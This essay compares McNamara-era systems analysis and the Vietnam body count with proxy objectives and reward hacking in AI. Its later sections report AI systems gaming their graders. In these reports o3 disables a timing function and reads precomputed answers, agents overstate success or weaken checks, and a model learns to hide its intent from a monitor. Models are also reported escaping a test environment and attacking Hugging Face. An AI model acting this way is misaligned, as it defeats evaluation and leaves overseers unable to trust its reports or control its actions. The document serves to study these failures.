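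Enthoven and Rowen were still economists at RAND when they wrote *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961), and they thanked Hitch and McKean for their help. They compared the armed services to a college student living on his father's money. A household with a fixed income has to choose between law books and a car, but the student asks for each in turn, and what he gets depends on what he asks for. They wanted to improve choices among weapons, research projects and budgets. They said little about how to run a war, and noted that a command structure suited to fighting one might be wrong for making those choices.

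Alain Enthoven joined the Pentagon in 1961 and led many of its new analysts, at first under Hitch and from 1965 as head of a separate Systems Analysis office. In the American Heritage interview *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, he explained that they had opposed the Air Force's B-70 bomber because it was very expensive and Soviet missiles could destroy it on the ground, whereas a surprise attack could not knock out missile submarines. They were judging new weapons by Wohlstetter's test of what would survive an attack.

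The office also corrected a misleading comparison of NATO and Warsaw Pact forces. According to Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, the Army had counted divisions one for one, although American divisions had more firepower and support. Enthoven's staff counted men, tanks and guns instead, and found the two sides roughly equal.

The war in Vietnam was largely outside the office's authority. Westmoreland answered to the Pacific commander and, through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to McNamara. Enthoven advised McNamara but could not give Westmoreland orders. Enthoven and his aide K. Wayne Smith later described their work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), and only one of its nine chapters is about managing defence in wartime.

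Enthoven and his office had some influence on how many soldiers went to Vietnam. The chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a* shows him in 1966 reporting on changes the Army wanted in the deployment plan and explaining the bookkeeping. This is not evidence that he influenced what the soldiers did there.

The dates also count against blaming his office. *The War in Numbers* says that in the early 1960s American officials already paid most attention to the ratio of South Vietnamese to Viet Cong losses and to the ratio of weapons captured. Hitch left the Pentagon in 1965, the year that American ground troops arrived in force. McNamara left in February 1968, ten months before the Ninth Division began Operation Speedy Express, and Enthoven left a month after it began.

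### The McNamara fallacy

The critics' best argument is that McNamara and his analysts created a culture in which officials took numbers seriously and neglected everything else. They say such a culture would have produced something like the body count no matter who was in charge of it, so their argument doesn't depend on who introduced the count.

Daniel Yankelovich, who studied public opinion, described the danger in 1971, in a passage that Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* reproduces. People first measure whatever is easy to measure. They then disregard what they can't easily measure, presume it isn't important, and finally conclude that it doesn't exist. Yankelovich called this last step "suicide". An official in Vietnam might count bodies because he can, and leave out whether villagers trust the government because he has no figure for it. He might then assume that their trust doesn't matter,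 and approve the shelling of a village as if its people had no opinion of the government.

The name "McNamara fallacy" came into wide use later, and Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits the management writer Charles Handy. Yankelovich was more careful than the name suggests. He described what happens when people apply McNamara's discipline "too literally" and did not object to measurement itself.

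The management scholar Leo McCann argues more broadly, in *'Killing Is our Business and Business Is Good'* (2017), that a business style of management that began in the Second World War led officials to concentrate on measures of progress and neglect strategy, politics and ethics. In McCann's account, it also gave Congress and the public a false picture of steady progress in Vietnam. The misleading figures McCann lists include the share of the population living in secure areas and the number of terrorist incidents, so on this view a better number than the body count would not have solved the problem.

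Stockfisch, a critic from within RAND, argued in *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (1976) that when top officials control spending in detail, the organizations below them shape their information to win funding. Each service could feed doubtful data into an untested model of combat to get the answer it wanted, and all the results looked equally objective. Stockfisch thought quantitative analysis had gone wrong after 1945 because it became a tool of advocacy. Programme budgeting gave McNamara more control over spending, so it probably strengthened the services' temptation to shape their information.

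Stockfisch was writing about budgets and weapons, but his argument also applies to a battalion commander whose superiors judge him by figures he supplies. The commander's temptation to inflate them may not have come from McNamara's reforms. Army officers wrote the performance reports that decided promotions, and would have done so under any budget system. *The War in Numbers* doubts that the military would have been much less statistical without McNamara, and notes that its briefings stayed full of numbers long after he left.

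McNamara's conduct only partly fits the fallacy. He had used statistics to help manage Army Air Forces operations in the Second World War, and he liked briefings full of figures. But in October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics he trusted. By the same account he was furious, and he asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again. His mistake that autumn was to reject figures that contradicted his hopes, whereas someone who simply trusted numbers too much would have accepted them.

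By October 1966 McNamara was paying attention to things that nobody could count. In *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, he told President Johnson that the enemy was probably losing more than 60,000 men a year, but he did not treat this as a sign of victory. He wrote that enemy morale had not broken, that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon, and that the effort to win over the countryside had, if anything, gone backward (McNamara, 1966). A man who believed that only measurable things exist would not have written this, though it is fair to ask why he kept sending troops.

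### McNamara's defence of counting

Nearly thirty years later, McNamara defended the body count in *In Retrospect*, written with VanDeMark. He had followed a rule since his time at Harvard, he says there, that an official needs an objective and a plan, and must then check whether the plan is working. If it isn't, he should revise the plan or change the objective. Vietnam had no front line to follow, so McNamara looked for other signs: targets destroyed in the North, traffic on the enemy's supply route, prisoners, captured weapons and enemy dead. He granted that nobody can quantify honour or beauty, but he thought people ought to count what they can, including deaths in a war of attrition.

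This is correct as far as it goes. Judging whether an enemy is losing men faster than he replaces them requires some estimate of his losses. But the argument justifies the count only if attrition was a sensible strategy, and McNamara presents that strategy as Westmoreland's. The documents show that McNamara had a larger share in it than he suggests. Daddis recounts in *No Sure Victory* (2009) that McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave Westmoreland his goals for the year at a conference in Honolulu in February 1966. One was to wear down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Others concerned the security of the population, and Westmoreland himself decided that attrition had to come first.

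McNamara also admits that the CIA was right, and Westmoreland wrong, about the enemy's staying power in 1967, and that the enemy largely controlled its own casualties. By his Harvard rule, the United States should have changed its plan or its objective. The counts were useful to the extent that they raised doubts, but the United States kept to its strategy.

One might still defend an inflated count as a guide to trends, since a bathroom scale that always reads five pounds too high still shows whether its owner is losing weight. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* contains such an argument, which accepts that reports overstated enemy losses but describes the bias as "reasonably consistent".

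The Systems Analysis office's own figures cast doubt on the claim that systems analysis was to blame for the body count. Thayer's collection shows that in January 1968 the office compared each year's body count with its estimate from captured documents.

| | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body count | 35,500 | 55,500 | 88,100 |
| Estimate from captured documents | 26,200 | 43,200 | 58,000 |
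| Excess of the count over the estimate | 35% | 28% | 52% |

The body count rose by 59 per cent from 1966 to 1967, but the estimate of enemy deaths rose by only 34 per cent. If the estimates were right, more than half of the apparent increase was due to greater exaggeration. The estimates were rough, and the analysts had so few documents about guerrillas that they used the same guerrilla death rate for all three years. But nobody had good evidence that the bias was constant, and one would expect it to grow if commanders were under growing pressure to show results. Even a constant bias would have mattered, because the crossover point depended on the actual number of losses as well as the trend.

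### Too many measures

Greg Daddis, an Army officer and historian, rejects the usual story that the Army judged the war by body counts alone. He found that MACV compiled monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports, which included air sorties, weapons losses, the security of roads and bases, and control of the population. Askonas puts the number of measures at more than 180. One of the most ambitious was the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American advisers graded the security and development of individual hamlets and computers in Saigon processed the results.

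Daddis argues that MACV's officers had no way to tell which of these figures mattered. He borrows the political scientist Scott Gartner's term "dominant indicator" for the number an organization treats as its central measure of performance. In Daddis's view, MACV never found useful dominant indicators, partly because few of its officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency and partly because they never agreed on a strategy. They followed McNamara's advice to measure everything measurable but seldom connected the measures to their objectives, and so in effect "measured nothing".

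He contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944. Allied commanders there could measure the ground they had taken and count the Germans they had killed or captured, and more of either brought them closer to winning. In Operation Attleboro, from September to November 1966, American units north-west of Saigon reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Viet Cong division. American artillery fired more than 14,000 rounds on one day. After the first week of November, the Viet Cong stopped fighting and withdrew toward Cambodia. They returned when the Americans left, and they had kept their political hold on the province.

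The right measure depended on the task. Daddis thinks the body count made sense for battles against North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands, but was a poor guide to whether a village in the Mekong Delta was freeing itself from the Viet Cong. Among senior officers, Ewell, who commanded the Ninth Division, defended body counts, while Abrams thought the security of the population was the proper test. But Daddis notes that Abrams never revised MACV's measures after he took command.

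Measures other than the body count could distort behaviour too. *The War in Numbers* describes how American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols in 1964 by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols then concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to find the enemy. Suppose a crew can search 40 boats a day in a crowded area where one in 2,000 carries weapons, or five a day in a quiet area where one in 50 does. On average, the crew would find five times as many armed boats in the quiet area, despite making one-eighth as many searches.

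In 1956 Hitch had mocked analysts who listed every measure they could think of and left the customer to make sense of the results. MACV's reports had the same fault on a much larger scale. A general can't do much with 180 figures if nobody has worked out how they relate to the survival of the South Vietnamese government.

Daddis gives strong evidence that MACV's headquarters had too many measures to interpret, but this evidence matters less for the units that did the fighting. A battalion commander could report dozens of figures and still know that his superiors would ask him about only one, so many combat officers worked under a single measure. Askonas, who relies heavily on Daddis, places the worst problems with the body count in the field.

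### Would RAND's rules have caught the error?

An analyst who followed Hitch and McKean's rules would have rejected the body count as a general test of progress, since enemy deaths were at most a means to a South Vietnamese government that could survive. The analyst would also have noticed a spillover, because the Ninth Division got credit for the dead while the officials trying to win over the survivors had to deal with much of the resulting harm.

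The kill ratio, enemy deaths divided by American deaths, had the same faults as other ratio tests. Suppose the enemy can replace 100,000 men a year. An army that kills 50,000 a year and loses 5,000 has a ratio of ten to one, but the enemy grows stronger. An army that kills 120,000 and loses 20,000 has a ratio of only six to one, but the enemy shrinks. The ratio is higher for the first army, which is failing at attrition, and it doesn't show whether the second army's success is worth 15,000 more American lives.

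The rules would have allowed narrower uses of the body count. A commander could reasonably have compared two ways of laying ambushes on the same jungle trail by counting the enemy soldiers each one killed, if he could reliably identify the dead.

People trained at RAND did apply some of this reasoning. Enthoven and Smith say their office produced pilot studies that debunked the body count and showed that the enemy could fight on for years even if the inflated figures were true. But Barrett, who reviewed their book for *Time*, writes that the office's essentially technical role kept it out of the main decisions about the war. He adds that the Joint Chiefs dismissed the informal studies Enthoven offered, and reports the two men's complaint that nobody insisted on systematic efforts to understand the war.

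The documents support much of this. In their May 1967 article on who started the fighting, the office's analysts asked whether the emphasis on attrition was "practical or wise". In September 1968 they called any attrition strategy "untenable" if the enemy kept control of his losses. They had asked how the enemy would respond, as Wohlstetter had in his study of air bases.

The office published these articles in a monthly report and sent out about 350 copies of each issue, some to commanders, the CIA and the White House staff. According to Thayer, who edited the collected volumes, the first page carried a notice that the report was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the defense secretary's views. Readers who answered a questionnaire used the report mainly for information and analysis, and much less for making policy. One official at MACV called it the best analytical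 periodical he had seen on Vietnam, but added that it had little competition.

The report began only in January 1967, almost a year after the Honolulu conference, so its articles could not have influenced the original choice of strategy. Barrett makes a similar point about the office's study of the bombing of North Vietnam, which came after the crucial decision. Enthoven later blamed Westmoreland, saying he did not want a hard-nosed scientific evaluation of operations. But McNamara could have ordered one much earlier. Barrett finds no satisfactory explanation in the book for why McNamara demanded such analysis of bombers but not of the war.

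The analysts did not always choose better measures than the Army did. They published articles on kill ratios, and in September 1968 they used the number of enemy killed to assess how much South Vietnam's forces had improved, expressing the improvement as an equivalent number of American troops. By this measure, a South Vietnamese battalion that kept the Viet Cong out of ten villages without a fight would appear to have achieved nothing.

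The Army Staff objected the next month. Its reviewers pointed out that the office had overlooked the South Vietnamese forces' own losses and had not considered their assigned missions, leadership and morale. They wrote that the number of enemy killed, though encouraging, was "not a true measure" of overall effectiveness. They also criticized the study that called attrition untenable because it counted an allied operation with a dozen fights as one operation with contact, but counted every enemy attack separately. This made it harder to compare the two sides' influence on casualties.

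The Army was right to object to rating forces by enemy dead, and Hitch or McKean might well have made the same objection. The office probably made this mistake partly because it depended on data from Vietnam, and enemy dead was one of the few results it could compare across different kinds of units.

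## How do proxy objectives fail in AI systems?

Like the Pentagon's analysts, developers of AI systems need results they can count and compare, but they need far more of them. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers or actions, a computer gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since the computer may have to calculate millions of rewards, the reward is usually a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose.

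The simplest proxy is a hand-written formula. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game earned points for collecting "powerups" and learned to spin in circles collecting them instead of following the track. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a newer case, in which an AI research agent had to improve a system that sorts items into nested groups and was scored on how coherent the groups were. It raised its score by making ever more and smaller groups, until those at the deepest levels held single items, which made them perfectly coherent but useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added another measure, but the agent still never met all three of their targets at once in 15 runs.

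Developers can't write a formula for a helpful answer, so they often train a second model to supply the reward. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and this reward model learns to predict their choices. It can also learn to reward features nobody intended. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it mentioned them more. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

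For computer code, the proxy is often a set of automated tests. Suppose a program has to sort any list of numbers, but the tests use only three lists. A program that stores the three correct answers and prints the right one will pass every test, but it can't sort any other list.

### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system given a proxy that rises with some of the attributes of the world a person values and omits the rest. The person always prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

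A small example shows what happens. A video app fills 100 minutes of a user's day with two kinds of video, one that earns advertising revenue and one that informs the user. Suppose that doubling the minutes for either kind adds 10 points of value. If the first kind gets x minutes and the second gets y, total value is

V = 10 log₂x + 10 log₂y, where x + y = 100

The proxy counts only the first term. The app starts with 20 minutes of the first kind and 80 of the second.

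| Minutes for revenue (x) | Minutes for information (y) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 43.2 | 106.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 56.4 | 112.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 63.2 | 106.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 64.9 | 98.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 66.4 | 33.2 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises total value, because the app shows too few of the videos that earn money. After 50 minutes, total value falls while the proxy keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. The last step in the table adds 0.1 to the proxy but lowers total value by 33 points.

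Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two main conditions, optimizing a proxy that omits some valued attributes will eventually push total value below any given level, however low. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, where how far depends on the level chosen. The result holds for any optimization method the system uses.

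The outcome depends heavily on the floor. If the app had to keep at least 10 minutes for informative videos, it would end at 98.1, somewhat worse than where it started. If it had to keep at least 30, it would end at about 110, better than where it started. The theorem therefore does not show that every incomplete proxy is harmful, or that harm comes early.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered is to make the system leave the omitted attributes as they are. In the example this is safe but useless, since all 100 minutes are taken and the app can't add revenue videos without removing others. Another is for people to revise the proxy as they go. At the start, moving one minute to revenue videos gains about 0.72 points and loses 0.18, so the app should increase revenue. Once the split is even, a person should stop the app or change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that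 regular revision gives steady gains if the system moves slowly compared with the people supervising it and doesn't waste resources. Without the assumption about waste, they could guarantee nothing better than switching the system off at once. The revisions also require somebody to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those that are hard to measure.

### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

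Skalse and colleagues asked for a stronger guarantee. They call a proxy unhackable if no change that raises its expected value can lower the expected true reward. In symbols, let J₁(π) be the true value of a policy π, which is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and let J₂(π) be its proxy value. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

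"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It ignores whether the kitchen is clean, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

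That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 a day to the owner, and one that does nothing except clean the attic one day in ten is worth 0.1. The proxy gives them 0 and 0.1, so it ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system may choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Limiting the comparison to policies that score nearly the best on the proxy doesn't change this. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the system chooses from a finite list of policies, but the proof doesn't show how a developer who can't write down the true reward could find one.

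The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts a proxy as hackable if it misranks any two policies, even by a tiny amount and even if training would never come across them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, which requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this definition, hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a worse true result than that policy gave. By this test, the video app would be hacking at 90 minutes but not at 70.

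### Four ways a measure can come apart from a goal

These theorems show that optimizing a proxy can go wrong but explain less about why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure.

The mildest kind of proxy failure, called regressional, comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only loosely related to ability, so the tallest candidates will usually be good but not as good as their height suggests. If a score is the sum of ability and luck, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, a player who scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better in ability. Choosing by score still helps, and it helps more the higher the score.

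Extremal failure happens when optimization goes beyond the range where anyone has checked the measure. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Causal failure happens when somebody changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks although they have learned nothing more. Adversarial failure happens when someone with other aims exploits the measure. In the supposed case from colonial India that gave the "cobra effect" its name, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The forms overlap. A coding agent that rewrites its own tests changes the measure, as the teacher does, and it does so because developers rewarded it for passing tests.

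Heavy optimization of a proxy can stop helping or do active harm, depending partly on how large the proxy's rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, and that long tails favour harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but triggers a bug that gives it the top score. A system that generates 10 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick such an answer about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will do so 63 per cent of the time, and with 10,000, almost always.

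### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which means generating many answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and checked the gold model's score.

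The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started. The gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

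Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, keeping the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of about 0.75, and keeping the best of 147 gives the maximum of 1. Keeping the best of 22,000 brings the score back down to 0.75, so most of the extra computing lowers the score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. Larger language models gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. Developers often penalize a system for moving too far from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier. Simple noise can't be the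 whole explanation for the fall in the gold score, because under regressional failure with bell-curve noise the score would have kept rising.

The design's main weakness is that the gold model was only a model of human preferences. The experiment measured how one model's scores diverged from another's, and people might have disagreed with both. The language models were also versions of GPT-3, which is very old by current standards.

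Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. Overoptimization persisted after correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models for such weaknesses and reports severe failures in some categories.

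Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, which assumes that the true values of answers follow a bell curve, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence, or d². More optimization is therefore useful only while K is below about log M. Data also helps very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times as many, raises it by only about 40 per cent.

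This formula fitted the results of Aouad and colleagues' experiments well. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and the two are hard to tell apart over this range. Whichever formula is right, their work gives good reason to doubt that developers can escape overoptimization just by collecting more ratings. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this formula with human raters.

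### Reward hacking in frontier models

In those experiments, the proxy's errors were hidden inside a reward model. The most capable models now also exploit the code that scores them, and they can often explain that this is not what the user wanted. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, gives detailed examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and disabled the function the scorer needed to time the program properly. The testers asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

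The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, occurring in at least 30 per cent of runs, and in one task o3 eventually hacked in every run. A likely reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

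*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a wider range of work, including five settings that did not involve coding. A model acting as a salesperson could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A customer service model could send its rating link to friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones. Every frontier model tested exploited such loopholes at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

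They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may be due to the later models' greater ability, because the earlier ones sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to cheat. But if models learn to exploit tests while training on code, one would expect the larger rise in coding.

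*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a consistent result from another benchmark, in which DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9 per cent. It also warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on what a model can see and what the testers count as hacking.

That warning applies to the newer figures that Rogero collects. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. At the software company Cursor, an AI auditor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark and judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its standard software tasks than any other public model it had tested there. These figures show that the problem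 is still common, but they can't establish a trend. Studies comparing models on the same test have produced conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more.

AI systems' methods of gaming proxy objectives have become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. The behaviour also occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce examined records of people using coding agents and found that the agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained severe cases.

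### What has reduced it?

Asking a model not to cheat has given mixed results. METR tried several instructions on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs of o3 for each. The model planned to hack in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, 80 per cent when told not to cheat, 70 per cent when told not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when asked to use only the methods the designer intended. A difference of 10 points is only two runs, so none of these requests clearly helped.

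Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with specific instructions. When they named the exploit and forbade it, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate, and almost disappeared in the sales setting. Telling models they could skip tasks they could not do also helped in one setting, where one of several tasks had an empty instruction file. The share that made up an answer fell to 7 per cent for Grok and below 3 per cent for the rest. Neither method worked as well for coding problems with a faulty test, and developers can forbid an exploit by name only if they already know about it.

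Fixing the scoring removes that exploit, and Rogero reports general agreement that tests that are harder to exploit reduce hacking. But models may then look for another exploit. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, where agents had been finding answers, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

METR suggests using a second model as a monitor to find exploits, and then repairing the scoring code. It warns that lowering the reward when the monitor detects hacking also rewards hacking that the monitor can't detect. OpenAI researchers found such an effect when they trained a model against a monitor that read its written reasoning. The model could learn to hide its intentions while continuing to hack.

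*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes ways to detect activity inside a model that is associated with reward hacking and adjust it while the model works. Adjustments derived from coding tasks also worked on tasks in ordinary language and did not reduce the model's abilities. This is promising, but a method that works on known kinds of hacking may miss new ones.

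In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It hypothesises that newer training environments have reduced one contributing fault, which it calls biased reasoning.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right scores

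A system can also fail even when its scores are accurate. Rogero describes a study in which researchers trained models to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, so the models learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from. The models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia and 10 per cent of those from another do. A model that looks only at the hospital's markings will be right 90 per cent of the time. At a new hospital where half the patients have pneumonia, the markings won't help, and the model will be right only about half the time. Every label in the training data was correct, but a model could still score well on that data by learning to recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

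Rogero calls this reward hacking, but it's useful to distinguish that from *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training and then pursues it in new situations where it no longer matches what the developers wanted. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a perfect judge would have given the same scores during training. If the judge would have marked down the stored answers that passed the sorting tests, the proxy was wrong, and better scoring would correct it. If the judge would have agreed with every score, as with the X-rays, the problem is what the system learned from them, and training needs more varied examples, such as scans from many hospitals with different rates of disease.

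In frontier models the two are often mixed. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. It had presumably learned to cheat during training, where cheating raised its reward, and carried the habit over. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a file, although no answers were there. It probably learned to look for them because a flawed proxy rewarded doing so, but the habit then persisted without that reward.

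According to Rogero, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 beliefs about what users wanted and what an automatic grader would reward, then made the two conflict. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and more so as training went on. Doing what the user wants and satisfying the grader lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader is right, so training on those cases can't separate the two goals. Training on cases where the grader is wrong favours satisfying the grader.

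### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

Training that teaches a model to satisfy graders generally might also teach it worse behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in the company's real coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Rogero writes that the models deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research much more often. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

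The most successful remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model could still hack, but it was then following instructions and did not learn to disobey them. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research has found that the protection is incomplete.

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's result directly because they had neither its models nor its training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, they described the possible hacks to the models and told the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the hacks.

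All four models learned to hack in the first version under most settings, despite the instruction, and two did in the second. Other misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models had an overall misalignment score of 12.8 per cent, but most of that came from one test, "Frame Colleague", on which it misbehaved 65 per cent of the time. On three other tests, its rate was between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent. A comparison model trained the same way, but with the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly toward misbehaviour, so hacking may not explain the whole score.

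Golechha and colleagues also found that in two of the four models, reading the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. In a further version that combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model learned to hack and its misalignment score fell. The open models were probably weaker than Anthropic's, and their training differed in many details, so these results don't refute the original finding. But they show that a model can learn to hack its rewards without becoming much worse in other ways.

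## How much of the AI problem did Hitch and McKean anticipate?

Hitch and McKean described several of the failures that AI researchers now study, some of them almost exactly. But they were writing about people comparing options on paper, and they had much less to say about optimizers that act by themselves, learn their own goals or cheat.

### Where the arguments match

In 1953 McKean called criteria the "practical counterparts of, or substitutes for," the functions people would like to maximize. Skalse and colleagues' work on reward hacking starts from nearly the same idea, with "proxy reward" in place of the criterion and "true reward" in place of the function. They assume that a true reward exists, even if nobody can write it down, but McKean doubted that even a firm's "profits" had a definite meaning until its managers had decided how they felt about risk and delay. If he was right, a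 developer who asks what a user really wants will sometimes find that the user hasn't decided.

The parallel with AI is weaker when it comes to how people choose the criterion. Hitch complained that analysts usually took the first plausible payoff function "which springs to mind". That describes the boat-racing game well, since its score already existed and looked like a reasonable guide to who was winning, but it doesn't describe reward models built from hundreds of thousands of human comparisons. Although more care might have prevented the boat-racing failure, developers who take great care still get overoptimization.

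Hitch also mocked analysts who tried several criteria and compromised among the results. AI developers do something similar when they train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models shared some errors. The practice is more defensible than the one Hitch attacked because the reward models all estimate the same thing, so their errors can cancel out, whereas Hitch's analysts were averaging measures of different things. Suppose three reward models each overrate one bad answer in ten. All three will overrate the same bad answer only once in 1,000 times if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all have the same flaw.

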